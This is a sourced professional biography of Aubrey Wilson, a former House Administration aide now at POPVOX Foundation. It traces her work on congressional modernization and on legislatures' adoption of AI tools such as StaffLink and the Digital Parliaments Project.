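# Aubrey Wilson: a professional biography, from House modernization to AI in legislatures

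## Who is Aubrey Wilson, and what did she do before joining the House Administration staff?

Aubrey Wilson is a former US House committee aide who works on how legislatures, especially Congress, use artificial intelligence. She is managing director of POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that helps legislatures adopt technology. Most of its staff are former congressional aides. Her work there focuses mainly on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, images or code on request. From 2020 to 2023, she worked for the House committee that oversees the chamber's operations.

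Wilson's title of managing director is recent. In mid-March 2026, Wilson (2026) still gave her post as director of government innovation and global initiatives in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Later that spring, she signed as managing director in *Keeping Pace*, the Foundation's monthly newsletter. Tews (2026) introduced her by that title on June 5 in *Can Congress Use AI?*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Anne Meeker, an earlier managing director, has returned to POPVOX, Inc., a separate company that builds civic technology.

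The list below gives her posts. The dates for her House posts from 2020 onward come from POPVOX Foundation's *Aubrey Wilson Biography* (2026) and the longer biography attached to Wilson's *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration’s Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (2025).

- Before her first House job (years unpublished): FreedomWorks, public policy team
- Until 2018: office of Representative Barry Loudermilk, latterly as legislative assistant
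- June 2018 to about the end of 2019: R Street Institute, federal affairs manager
- From January 2020: Congressional Fellow at the Committee on House Administration
- 2021 to 2022: Director of Oversight and Modernization at the same committee
- 2023: Deputy Staff Director there, and staff director of the Joint Committee on Printing
- Since 2023: POPVOX Foundation, as managing director from spring 2026

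### How the House runs itself

The House is loosely organized, which helps explain Wilson's career. It has 441 members, counting the six who represent Washington, D.C. and the territories and have no vote on final passage. Each member hires a staff, pays for it from an official allowance and sets the office's rules. Job titles are similar across offices. A legislative correspondent mostly drafts replies to constituents' letters, a legislative assistant follows a set of policy issues and advises the member on them, and a chief of staff runs the office. But working habits vary widely. Wilson told Tews that some members have banned AI tools in their offices, while the staffs of members with a technology background have fully adopted them.

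Committees have their own staffs and calendars. Roll Call's *Does your Congress need fixing?* (2024), an article about former aides who now work on congressional reform, reported that Congress has no central scheduling system, so members often have two hearings at the same hour, which both parties hate.

The Committee on House Administration, usually shortened to House Administration, is the permanent committee that oversees the chamber's internal operations, including the things all these offices share. Like other committees, it has a chair from the majority party and a "ranking member", the senior member from the minority, and each side has its own aides.

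Support offices provide day-to-day services. *The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report* (Bogan, Prokop and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve, including the Clerk, the Sergeant at Arms, the lawyers of the Office of the Legislative Counsel and the Chief Administrative Officer, or CAO. The CAO is an officer of the House, not an elected member. The CAO's organization handles purchasing, cybersecurity review and, through House Information Resources, technology. It puts every tool that a vendor or member proposes for official use through the same assessment, whatever its risk, which Wilson complained about in her 2026 testimony. Members can run their offices almost any way they like, but their staff have to wait for the CAO before officially using new software.

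In January 2019, the House created the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, nicknamed ModCom, as a temporary body to study how the chamber could work better, including its calendar, staff pay, technology and purchasing. It had six members from each party. Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington state, was chair, and Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, was vice chair. The committee could recommend changes but had no authority over legislation. It was originally due to end in 2019 but lasted four years and made more than 200 recommendations. House Administration then set up a Modernization Subcommittee to continue the work.

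Wilson's posts were all at House Administration, which had a separate staff from the Select Committee. People often confuse the two committees, which shared some members. In 2019, Zoe Lofgren and Rodney Davis, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on House Administration, also sat on the Select Committee.

### From Hillsdale to Loudermilk's office

Aubrey Wilson appears as Aubrey Neal in public records up to early 2022. None of the biographies gives both names, but those of Neal and Wilson both list a Hillsdale degree, a job as a House legislative assistant and the R Street post. Roll Call also reports that Wilson worked in Loudermilk's office. In February 2022, when Wilson held a post at House Administration, Bogan and colleagues thanked an Aubrey Neal there.

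She earned a bachelor's degree in political economics at Hillsdale College, a small private college in Michigan with a conservative reputation. The first job listed in her published biographies was at FreedomWorks, a limited-government advocacy group that grew alongside the Tea Party movement. According to R Street Institute's *Aubrey Neal*, she helped its public policy team vet and endorse candidates and set up a Judicial Reform Project.

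Wilson next worked for Loudermilk, a Republican who represents Georgia's 11th district, starting on Capitol Hill as a junior member of his staff. Tews also mentions that she worked as a legislative correspondent, which is normally an entry-level job, so she probably answered Loudermilk's mail before she advised him on bills. As his legislative assistant, she specialized in government reform, transportation, energy and labor policy. Technology was not among these areas, and the closest to her later work was government reform. In a House office, though, that phrase usually refers to the conduct of federal agencies, and nothing published about the job suggests that she dealt with the management of Congress itself.

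Even so, Wilson traces her interest in productivity to her time as a junior Loudermilk staffer. According to Roll Call, that was when she first realized how "Balkanized" Congress was, with each member and committee office largely running itself, and her interest grew from there.

She recalled this about six years later, when she worked on congressional reform full time, and her account may be neater than the experience was. Her biographies from the R Street years don't mention it. But other people independently found the condition she described. Bogan and colleagues reported on a group of engineers and designers whom TechCongress, a fellowship program for technologists, placed in the House in 2020. They found that offices shared little technology with one another, partly because each office could operate on its own terms. Tools for communicating with constituents followed no standard and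 did not connect to other systems. News of better ways of working also spread poorly among member offices, committees and the support offices.

Because each office is separate, a junior aide in a small one has no personnel department and may have nowhere to take a question about a difficult manager or a pay review. When Wilson spoke to Roll Call, her example of progress was a new human resources hub for all member and committee staff, which she called "a huge win". Someone who had worked in one of those offices might choose that example.

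In her 2025 testimony, Wilson counted members' autonomy to serve their own constituencies as part of the House's greatest asset. She credited individual offices with inventive uses of technology, but said the House had failed to turn those separate experiments into progress for the whole institution. On that view, the solution to the problems she saw in Loudermilk's office is better shared services, with members still in charge of their own staffs.

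### R Street and the case for a stronger Congress

She left Loudermilk's office for the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank in Washington that argues for free markets and "limited, effective government". She joined in June 2018 as a federal affairs manager, according to LegBranch, a website about Congress. People in such jobs generally present a think tank's ideas to congressional offices and allied groups, while others do most of the research.

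Her first assignment was to build up the American Institutions Network. She worked with R Street's governance team and outside groups from across the political spectrum to promote answers to executive overreach and strains on democratic norms. Her job evidently widened. According to a later R Street Institute biography, she also worked with two other teams, one on commercial freedom and one on civil society, education and work. In both descriptions, she brokered conversations and relationships between people of different parties. After Hillsdale, FreedomWorks and a Republican member's office, this is the first post in which work across party lines appears as part of the job.

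A free-market group can support spending public money on more legislative staff and technology as a way to build what specialists call congressional capacity, meaning the people, knowledge and tools Congress needs to do its constitutional work. When Congress lacks these, power shifts to the executive branch, because agencies know more than the members who are supposed to check them. Dan Lips, a former Senate aide at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar argument to Roll Call in 2024. He wanted a stronger Congress partly so that it could shrink the executive more effectively, and he pointed to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which had about 5,000 open recommendations and by his figure returned $133 for every dollar it spent.

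Progressives and conservatives can share this position while wanting different things from it, which made a network like hers possible. Wilson said in the same article that fixing Congress makes every policy goal "potentially more attainable". J.D. Rackey, a political scientist who worked for the Select Committee, raised a serious doubt about how far this goes. He told Roll Call that many of the incentives behind polarization lie outside Congress's control. Members perform for the cameras because conflict draws an audience that sends small donations, and better equipment doesn't change that. Rackey still thought internal reform was worth doing, but he thought dramatic change would need pressure from outside and from voters.

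R Street followed the Select Committee closely in its first year. Its paper *The 116th House of Representatives’ Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* described the committee's remit and membership and counted seven public hearings, another hearing for members and 29 recommendations up to September 1, 2019. The first five recommendations dealt with transparency and included a standard format for drafting and publishing bills. The other 24 covered staffing, technology and access for people with disabilities. Several concerned the CAO's technology arm, and one was for a transparent and timely way to approve new technologies from outside vendors, a subject Wilson returned to years later. All twelve committee members approved both sets of recommendations.

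It is hard to tell how much of this was her doing. Neither R Street biography credits her with the explainer or any other research on the Select Committee. The biographies indicate only that she worked with the governance team, on the health of American institutions, in the same months that R Street was tracking the committee. She would at least have known the agenda well before she had any official part in it.

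Neal's one surviving public comment from the end of this period appears in R Street Institute's *Beyond impeachment, is Congress getting anything else done?*, which quotes her as the institute's manager of federal government affairs. Discussing how Congress had changed since it impeached Bill Clinton in 1998, she called it "a completely different institution in many ways". The comment almost certainly dates from late 2019, since Donald Trump's first impeachment is the only one that falls within her time at R Street. It is a single sentence and names none of the differences, so it is weak evidence of her views.

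Wilson returned to the House in January 2020 on a fellowship at House Administration to track what became of the Select Committee's first recommendations.

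## Did she work for the Select Committee, and what did she do in the House from 2020 to 2023?

Wilson did not work for the Select Committee, but she worked closely with it as a member of House Administration's staff. The clearest evidence is in two lists at the back of the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022). One names the eleven people from the Select Committee who helped write the report, including a fellow and an aide on loan from the Government Accountability Office, but not Wilson. She is in the other, longer list, of people who "also supported the Committee and its members", as "Aubrey (Neal) Wilson", House Administration's Republican Director of Oversight and Modernization Initiatives. The entry also confirms that Aubrey Neal and Aubrey Wilson are the same person.

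The longer list includes several former Select Committee employees and gives their old committee jobs beside their names. Wilson's entry would probably do the same if she had worked there. She also did not claim a Select Committee post in her 2025 testimony, where she described herself as a former House Administration aide.

The confusion comes partly from press coverage. Roll Call placed Wilson "near" the Select Committee and called her a key contact between it and House Administration's Republicans, but the same article mentions "her time on ModCom". It also profiled J.D. Rackey, who did join the Select Committee as a congressional fellow, while Wilson was a congressional fellow at House Administration.

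The Select Committee had a single staff and budget. Its chair and vice chair approved every hire together, and the aides shared an office and worked for members of both parties. House Administration had a separate staff for each party, so the Select Committee's aides had to deal with both, and Wilson was their contact with the Republicans.

### Following up the recommendations

Each of the Select Committee's recommendations needed a two-thirds vote, so none could pass without support from both parties. Other House bodies had to carry them out. House Administration could issue regulations, the CAO and the Clerk ran the services involved, and the Appropriations Committee controlled the money.

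On March 10, 2020, when Wilson had been a fellow for about two months, the House passed House Resolution 756 to put the Select Committee's early recommendations into effect. The resolution dates from December 2019, before she arrived, so most of its substance was probably not her work, although the House passed an amended version. In the debate, Derek Kilmer, the Select Committee's chair, said that making recommendations was one thing and seeing them carried out "quite another". Zoe Lofgren, who then chaired House Administration, said that most attempts to reform Congress fade away and people forget them.

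Accounts differ on how many recommendations the resolution contained. The Congressional Record's *Moving Our Democracy and Congressional Operations Towards Modernization Resolution* (2020) has the full text and the debate. Rodney Davis, the senior Republican on the House Administration Committee, counted 29, William Timmons of South Carolina said "nearly 30", and Rob Woodall of Georgia said 30. The Select Committee's *Final Report* gives 30 in one chapter and 28 in the next.

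The resolution does not number its recommendations. It has 26 working sections, and some cover more than one proposal. The section on orientation for new members, for example, covers three. Compared with the Select Committee's numbered list, the resolution includes 28 of the first 29 recommendations. It leaves out number 17, which called for a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office that Congress closed in the 1990s. So 28 seems to be the best count for the resolution, while the two packages behind it contain 29.

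The Final Report also calls the resolution "nonbinding", which is a little misleading. The resolution did not make law, but much of its text instructs the House's own officers. Eighteen of the 26 sections require a plan, a study or a report, many due within 60 to 180 days. House Information Resources, the CAO's technology arm, had 90 days to describe a simpler way of approving outside technology, and 120 days to report on letting offices try new products before final approval. The Clerk had to give quarterly updates on four projects, including a tool for comparing versions of bills and a public database of committee votes.

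Nearly all of this went to House Administration, and many sections allowed the committee to issue regulations in response. Someone there had to know which reports had arrived and whether the next step was a regulation, an appropriation or a change in the law. Wilson's assignment was to track these recommendations across the legislative branch, and the reports would have been an obvious place to start, though no published account describes her daily work in 2020. The pandemic complicated the job by forcing Congress to work remotely for more than a year.

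Wilson later cited the House's human resources hub to Roll Call as a success. The Select Committee had proposed the hub in its sixth recommendation as a "one-stop shop" for the staff of members, committees and party leaders, with a physical office near members' offices, a website, and a board under a new deputy director of human resources. The House adopted the idea but not the new post. Section 101 of the resolution required the CAO to put an existing employee in charge and to use existing staff and resources. The program was to collect good hiring and management practices, survey staff every two years, review their benefits and improve the House's résumé bank.

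The CAO announced the hub in August 2021, seventeen months after the vote. The Select Committee marked the recommendation as implemented, and 51 people attended its briefing on how to use the hub in March 2022. This is good evidence that the service existed and that some staff wanted it, but it doesn't show whether the hub led anyone to stay in a House job, which was part of its purpose.

The Select Committee proposed the hub, the House ordered it and the CAO built it. Wilson was tracking recommendations when the House gave the order and held an oversight post when the CAO announced the hub. She was well placed to press for it, but no public record links her to a particular decision about it.

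### From the minority to the majority

Wilson's fellowship lasted a year, according to POPVOX Foundation, and in 2021 she became Director of Oversight and Modernization. Democrats had the majority, so Lofgren chaired the committee and Wilson worked for the Republican minority under Davis. A minority aide can't set a committee's agenda, but modernization was a better subject for one than most, since the Select Committee needed Republican votes for everything it did and Davis sat on both committees.

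House Administration implemented several Select Committee ideas in these years. It changed its regulations to let staff receive the full amounts available for student loan repayment, and it allowed committees to pay their interns. It also changed the House handbook to let committees hold occasional social events for their members. Wilson's title suggests that she handled the Republican side of such changes, but the Final Report credits the committee rather than individual aides. Her 2025 biography says she witnessed the House's response to the pandemic and to the attack of January 6, 2021, but mentions no specific role in either.

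The House was slower to carry out recommendations on technology than on human resources. By the end of 2022, it had made some progress on all ten technology recommendations in the early packages but had fully implemented none. The CAO had improved the approval process for vendors of cloud services, but not yet for all technology vendors.

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and Bryan Steil of Wisconsin became chairman of House Administration. Wilson became the committee's deputy staff director. According to her 2025 biography, she directed its oversight agenda, organized hearings and worked with members to match the House's services to their offices' needs. Barry Loudermilk, her former employer, was on the committee. She was also staff director of the Joint Committee on Printing, a small House and Senate committee that oversees the Government Publishing Office. Her biographies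 list that title but don't describe the work.

The Committee on House Administration (2023) included modernization among its aims in a paper for a meeting on February 28. It planned to work with the CAO to prioritize the Select Committee's recommendations and to support the House Digital Service, a team that builds software for House offices. It also planned a shared calendar to help committees avoid clashing hearings. On March 8, the committee adopted a new formula for members' office budgets, the first update since 1995. Wilson was one of the committee's senior aides at the time, though the chairman and members made these decisions.

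House Administration also created the Modernization Subcommittee at the beginning of 2023, as the Select Committee had asked in recommendation 201. The subcommittee had two members from each party, with Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, as chair and Kilmer as ranking member. Like the Select Committee, it seated members and witnesses around one table, and it could also take up legislation.

Wilson's biographies credit her with overseeing the subcommittee's "inaugural session". A session of Congress normally lasts a year, so this presumably means 2023, but she left for POPVOX Foundation during that year and her biographies don't give the month. The Subcommittee on Modernization's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) lists four events in 2023:

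- March 9: a hearing with Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO, on the state of House modernization
- April 26: a hearing on the Congressional Research Service, which supplies members with policy research
- September 13: a private roundtable on delays in drafting and publishing bills
- September 27: a hearing on the Government Accountability Office

If she left before September, only the two spring hearings took place while she was there. The subcommittee met to amend and vote on two bills in April 2024, after she had left. It was the first such session by any House Administration subcommittee in 31 years.

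### How many recommendations did the House carry out?

The Select Committee made 202 recommendations, 97 in its first two years and 105 in its last two. Their outcomes are hard to count, partly because the number 132 appears in two official tallies with different meanings.

At the end of 2022, the Select Committee reported that 132 recommendations were fully or partly implemented. Only 43 of those were complete. The Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation then counted "closed" recommendations instead and added two categories of closure: partly implemented recommendations that the House is unlikely to take further, and work that the subcommittee has left to another House office. Its *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives*, from December 2025, has the latest detailed count.

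| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 43 | Fully implemented | Select Committee |
| December 2022 | 132 | Fully or partly implemented | Select Committee |
| December 2024 | 113 | Closed, of which 67 implemented | Subcommittee on Modernization |
| December 2025 | 132 | Closed, leaving out 14 closed without implementation | Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation |

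The 2025 update's total of 132 closed recommendations leaves out those that the committees closed but did not implement, according to a footnote. Three of the subcommittee's closures in 2025 were of that kind, so the total is three less than the 135 closures the update lists separately, 43 by the Select Committee and 92 by the subcommittee. Adding all 14 recommendations that were closed but not implemented to the 132 gives 146 closed for any reason, with 56 still open. By mid-2026, 18 of the remaining open recommendations fell to other committees or needed action by House leaders, according to the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's *Modernization & Innovation* page.

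A closed recommendation may also fall short of what the Select Committee wanted. Recommendation 21 was for the House to let members' offices test new technologies, and the 2020 resolution had called for a report on the idea. The subcommittee closed the recommendation in 2025 as partly implemented. An advisory group of offices now tests tools that the House Digital Service has developed or approved, but offices can't test outside products on their own, because House Administration's oversight staff thought that would be a serious cybersecurity risk. The Digital Service also built the shared calendar that House Administration planned in 2023, which shows clashes between hearings, but as of late 2024 committees did not have to enter their schedules.

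Wilson worked on modernization while the Select Committee completed its first 43 recommendations and for part of the two years in which the subcommittee closed another 70. The published counts don't divide the work among aides or show how many of those 70 were closed before she left, so they can't measure her individual contribution.

### Did she work on AI in the House?

She may have, but there is no public evidence that she did. The Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation says AI was "barely on the House's radar" during the Select Committee's four years. None of the 105 recommendations from 2021 and 2022 mentions it. The Final Report, published about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives AI one paragraph in a chapter of ideas for future reformers. That paragraph is based on testimony about software that could help governments predict problems and test policies before adopting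 them.

In 2023, Wilson was deputy staff director and chatbots were suddenly in wide use. None of the subcommittee's four events that year was about AI, though the April hearing dealt with how the Congressional Research Service could use technology. Aides may have worked on AI outside those events, but it is hard to say how much of that year's work Wilson was there for without knowing which month she left. Her 2025 biography dates the start of her focus on generative AI to 2024, when she was already at POPVOX Foundation.

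## How did her work turn to AI at POPVOX Foundation?

Wilson began working on AI soon after she joined POPVOX Foundation in 2023, probably earlier than the 2024 date in her biography suggests. In her 2026 testimony, she said her focus on AI began when she arrived. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a POPVOX Foundation guide for Capitol Hill staff that seems to date from December 2023, supports this. It lists her and someone at the Foundation for American Innovation as the two contacts for questions about AI tools. The guide introduces ChatGPT and Claude, along with programs that generate images, transcribe speech and estimate the fiscal effect of a tax or spending proposal. It also warns that Congress had approved only some of these tools for official use.

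### The organization she joined

Marci Harris, the Foundation's founder and executive director, had run into the same problems as Wilson while working for the other party. She was an aide to Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee during its work on the Affordable Care Act, when the number of emails from constituents rose sharply. Harris told Roll Call that she kept a list of things to fix, but that there was nowhere in Congress to take ideas about its digital systems. She started POPVOX.com in 2010 and the nonprofit in 2021.

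Harris still heads both the company and the nonprofit, according to POPVOX's *Team*. Wilson says congressional staff trust the Foundation because it is philanthropically funded and vendor-neutral. The shared leadership slightly complicates the claim of neutrality, since the Foundation and the company have built software for Congress together.

The Foundation was already involved in House modernization before Wilson arrived, so she stayed close to her old subject. Anne Meeker, who helped start the Foundation, testified to the Select Committee in 2022, and POPVOX, Inc. credits her testimony with inspiring recommendations that led to a House project called CaseCompass. In *Testimony Related to the Establishment and Scope of the House Office of Talent Management* (April 2024), Wilson and Taylor J. Swift, another former House aide at the Foundation, also asked for a data management plan for Congress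 and an agreement between the two chambers to develop technology together.

In her 2025 testimony, Wilson said the Foundation tests its ideas with pilots, workshops and prototypes. One example is Departure Dialogues, which it launched with four partner groups in 2025 to collect advice for Congress from former federal civil servants. Participants recorded a video or filled in a survey, and an open-source AI tool grouped their answers by theme. The Foundation presents the project as a model for large-scale research by committees. But the project collected only dozens of submissions, few enough for one aide to read, so it hasn't yet tested the tool at the scale where a committee would need it.

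### Her reasons

Wilson's argument for AI begins with a shortage of staff. She told Roll Call in January 2024 that fixing Congress helps every policy goal "because it increases Congress' capacity to do it". The former aides in that article all thought Congress needed more staff and needed to keep experienced people longer, and most wanted higher pay. But Congress had already raised staff budgets in 2022 after decades of stagnation, and House Republicans wanted to cut the deficit, so another large increase looked unlikely. The former aides thought new technology could partly make up for the shortage, and Wilson focused on AI.

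She gave Tews a more personal explanation in June 2026, saying that the Foundation's staff were mostly "recovering congressional staffers" who had become frustrated with the technology and resources they had. That fits the slow progress on technology while she was in the House. She doesn't explain in either interview why she left House Administration in the same year she became deputy staff director.

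By 2026 Wilson was also arguing that Congress had to keep up with everyone else. The Foundation calls the failure to keep up the "pacing problem". *Legislative Modernization and the Legislative Strengthening “Stack”* (Harris, 2024) divides it into three gaps, in which legislatures fall behind the industries they regulate, the executive branch, and modern practice in their own offices. In the first issue of *Keeping Pace*, the newsletter she edits, Wilson told staff that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already dealing with Congress using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a whole task without a person directing each step.

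This makes the capacity argument less hopeful than it was in 2024. If outside groups can produce more messages with AI, an office may need AI just to handle its mail as well as it did before. There is also little evidence of how much time the tools save. In 2025, Wilson told the House that an AI tool for searching the European Parliament's archives had cut the time users spent finding and analyzing documents by 80%. That figure came from Anthropic, whose model runs the tool, and she gave no comparable figure for a congressional office.

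### Her titles and her own work

Wilson was director of government innovation in January 2024 and director of global initiatives by December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Aubrey Wilson* also lists the earlier title. In the global role, she did more work for foreign parliaments but kept training congressional staff.

She was interested in other countries' legislatures before she held the title. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era*, a report published in January 2024, covered how Congress and legislatures elsewhere were adopting AI to work more efficiently. It is her earliest substantial publication on AI, but she wrote it with Harris, so it is hard to tell which ideas were hers.

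Wilson also worked on legislatures and democracy more broadly. In 2024 she held a Bertelsmann Foundation fellowship on the future of democracy. She then hosted *Gavel In*, a podcast that POPVOX Foundation made at the start of the 119th Congress to teach new members how the institution works.

### Training congressional staff

Wilson usually trains one office at a time. A chief of staff invites the Foundation in, and the office's Washington staff sit around a conference table, sometimes with the district staff. Wilson told Tews that the traditional method, a slide presentation to a large room, makes staff reluctant to ask what they want to know. An aide may wonder whether a chatbot could do part of the job but not want to say so in front of strangers.

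She starts with which AI tools staff may use, which is confusing. As of June 2026, the House had approved ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, while the Senate had approved all of these except Claude. The office may also have its own policy, and if it doesn't, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one. She then explains what a large language model is and how to write a prompt, and puts the same question to several approved models so that staff can compare the answers. Some attendees have never logged on to ChatGPT.

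She describes modest uses of AI. Early on, staff often asked for help inventing acronyms for bill titles. Her favorite use is putting a complicated policy, such as the appropriations process, into language a constituent would understand. Many district offices also use AI to translate information about federal services into other languages.

The newsletter *Keeping Pace* gives similar advice. It suggests that staff tell a chatbot who they are, giving the abbreviation "AGI" as an example. AGI usually means artificial general intelligence in an AI company, but adjusted gross income on a tax form. A chatbot is more likely to choose the right meaning if an aide mentions working on health policy for an Iowa member and having heard the term from a healthcare company. The newsletter promises "no asks", although its first issue also points readers to a podcast in which Wilson argues for a new House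 technology office.

House staff needed this training. The House's technology offices approved tools but left members to decide how their staff should use them. House-run training, delivered by Microsoft, began only in February 2026. Wilson testified a month later that staff in every session she had taught on Capitol Hill said they felt behind, unsure what the rules allowed and overwhelmed about where to start.

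It is harder to tell how much difference the training has made. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Resources for MPs and Parliament Staff*, a directory entry apparently in the Foundation's own words, mentions "several trainings" since 2023 but gives no total. Wilson told Tews that members and staff came back to work in 2026 more curious about AI and more ready to learn. She is well placed to notice, but she mostly sees offices that invited her, and members who have banned AI are probably less likely to invite her.

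### StaffLink

At the start of 2025, the Foundation worked with POPVOX.com to build StaffLink, a chatbot for new congressional staff and interns. The website is public and its code is open source. Wilson has described StaffLink to Congress as the Foundation's work and has not claimed to have designed it.

According to POPVOX Foundation's *About* page, when a user asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. It sends these with the question to an OpenAI model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The documents include guides to junior jobs, such as scheduler, press assistant and driver, and advice on ethics rules, housing around Washington and salary negotiations. Another page lists the most common questions.

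The Foundation also limits the model's "creativity" setting, and says this makes it draw only on the documents. The setting makes the model's choice of words more predictable, but it doesn't stop the model from adding things that aren't in the documents. Retrieval reduces invented answers, but the software can still find the wrong passage or rely on an outdated guide. The Foundation's page gives no test results to support its claim that the method "ensures accurate answers."

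The Foundation submitted StaffLink for official House use through a congressional sponsor in February 2025. When Wilson testified on December 17, 2025, the House had neither approved nor rejected it. She said members who had submitted other tools reported similar delays. In March 2026 she testified, without naming StaffLink, that reviews often took more than a year and that some submissions got no formal response. Civic Tech Field Guide's *StaffLink* entry still marked the tool as active that month. Neither the House nor the Foundation appears to have announced a decision since.

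StaffLink seems easy to approve because it answers from job guides, not constituents' files, and the House has approved ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as the model behind StaffLink. The House could still justify a careful review, since a user might type something confidential into the tool and the House would have to trust a small nonprofit's website as well as OpenAI. Ten months without an answer is much harder to justify, especially for a tool meant for people starting work in a Congress that lasts two years. StaffLink is probably also less useful than it was when the Foundation submitted it, because an aide can now give an approved chatbot the same guides and ask it the same questions.

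The Foundation also meant StaffLink to demonstrate what a chatbot made for Congress could do. Through StaffLink, Wilson has gained direct experience of the approval process she wants Congress to change, so her complaint is well informed, though her organization has its own application pending.

### The Digital Parliaments Project

Wilson's main international work is the Digital Parliaments Project, which helps legislatures turn paper records into searchable data and adopt new technology. According to her 2025 biography, she managed the project and was in continual contact with the parliaments it helps. It is unclear whether she still runs it day to day as managing director.

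The idea came out of a meeting of Caribbean politicians in Miami in September 2024. ParlAmericas (2024), an organization of legislatures in the Americas, listed participants from at least nine countries, including Barbados, Guyana, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago. According to Harris, the participants had to pick one project that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, could support to benefit the whole region. They chose common standards for parliamentary data. With every parliament's records in the same format, developers could build one set of tools to summarize bills or compare laws between countries. The group also hoped AI companies could train models on the data, so that the models would reflect Caribbean issues and culture.

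The project started in January 2025, and the Trump administration shut USAID down later that year. By 2026 the partners were describing the project's origins a little differently. The House Democracy Partnership is a House commission that works with legislatures abroad. Its *Caribbean Regional Workshop* (2026), the agenda for a follow-up meeting, describes the need identified in 2024 as modern internal operations and access to tools, "especially to facilitate AI adoption". Harris's slides are probably the better record, because they date from three months after the first meeting. AI was part of the discussion, but the participants chose data standards.

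Data is a sensible place to start, because AI can't search records that exist only on paper. Wilson told the House in 2025 about two Estonian chatbots that help members and staff look up laws and follow bills. The chatbots search databases Estonia already had, and according to Harris, its parliament had been paperless for nearly 20 years.

ParlLink, the project's software, is meant to help other parliaments build such a base. The workshop agenda mentions tools for managing digitization, a shared dashboard, and optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into searchable text. ParlLink also structures the data, which generally means labeling the parts of a document so that software can distinguish a bill's title from its date or sponsor. The project also offers AI tools for analyzing documents and doing research, according to *Modern Legislative Tools for African Parliaments*,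 the Global Democracy Coalition's notice for an information session.

The agenda refers to a first cohort of parliaments without naming them, and countries that attended the 2024 meeting did not necessarily join. It is also unclear who owns the digitized records or where they are stored. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Parliaments Project* entry repeats the project's aims, which include helping parliaments stay independent and training their staff to maintain the systems. Those aims suggest that parliaments are supposed to keep control, but they don't specify ownership or storage. The agenda set aside time for cybersecurity and data protection but contains no terms.

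The results are just as hard to judge. The organizers planned a progress report and a ParlLink demonstration for September 12, 2026, followed by a discussion of what the first cohort had learned about data quality, staff adoption, technical infrastructure and political will. So the project evidently had working software and some experience to discuss. But the agenda gives no figures for documents digitized or staff time saved, and nobody outside the project and its partners seems to have published an assessment.

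The Foundation has since built a broader theory around this work, which it calls "Institutional AI". *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026), a guest article for the Foundation's newsletter on parliaments, describes AI systems that answer from a parliament's own records, and contrasts them with staff's use of consumer chatbots that have no access to a committee's records. Under this framework, only people may vote, sign documents or authenticate the official record, while AI can help with drafting and oversight to a degree that depends on the stakes. Wilson's training sessions teach staff to use the commercial chatbots they have now, while the Foundation promotes Institutional AI for later.

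Rey's best example is the National Assembly of Mauritius, which was outside the project. Without knowing about the Foundation's framework, it wrote its rules for AI first and then built a portal on its own parliamentary data. This is some evidence that the idea is practical and that a parliament can carry it out without the Foundation's help.

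## What has she asked Congress to do about AI?

Wilson wants Congress to approve AI tools faster, train the people who use them and run small trials before making large purchases. She made this case most fully in two testimonies about Congress's own use of AI, on December 17, 2025 and March 17, 2026. She told appropriators that Congress can't write AI laws, or oversee the agencies that use AI, from a position of "institutional dependency", but she proposed no rules for AI companies.

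### Her argument in December 2025

The Modernization Subcommittee held the December hearing on how members communicate with constituents and wanted examples from abroad. Wilson argued that the House already had the technical base and the inventive members it needed. She said the obstacle was "not capability, but process", because a member who found a promising tool had no clear way to get it approved.

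One of her examples was Ulysses, a set of eight tools that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies built for its members and staff. The chamber posts draft bills online, where people can write detailed comments instead of just voting for or against. Some bills attract tens of thousands of comments, too many for staff to read. One of the tools, Ulysses 6, groups comments that make similar arguments, even when they are worded differently. It also estimates how positive or negative the comments are and presents the results to legislators.

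The House has a similar problem. Its system for mass email campaigns handled more than 20 million messages in the first half of 2026, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). A tool like Ulysses 6 could show an office which arguments those messages contain, but not how common those arguments are in the district, because the people who write in are not a random sample. Another witness, Michael Neblo of Ohio State University, deals with this by inviting a random sample of constituents to online town halls. Wilson gave no figures for how accurately Ulysses 6 groups comments, and relied on a favorable description by the director of Bússola Tech, an organization that follows legislative technology.

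Her other main example was Bürokratt, an Estonian chatbot that lets people deal with eighteen government agencies in one place. They can renew an identity card, report a car accident or borrow a library book. Wilson thought a similar tool could help congressional caseworkers, the aides who sort out constituents' problems with federal agencies. Estonia has published the code for other governments to use, but connecting the federal agencies would probably be harder than setting up the software, because Congress doesn't run them and would need their cooperation.

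She then made three requests:

- **Open and faster purchasing.** The CAO should publish the House's technology and security requirements and its purchasing rules, and give members a clear way to suggest tools. Wilson also wanted alternatives to multi-year contracts, quick pilots for low-risk tools, and "sandboxes" where offices could test products before the whole House adopts them.
- **Quicker security review.** Wilson said that a one-year review didn't suit two-year terms, and gave StaffLink's delay as an example. She asked the subcommittee to find out what staff and organizational changes the CAO's cybersecurity office needed.
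- **A CAO who favors innovation.** House leaders were due to choose a successor to Catherine Szpindor, and Wilson urged them to pick someone who would work with the subcommittee on new tools. The CAO's organization runs both purchasing and security review, so this appointment could affect the other two requests.

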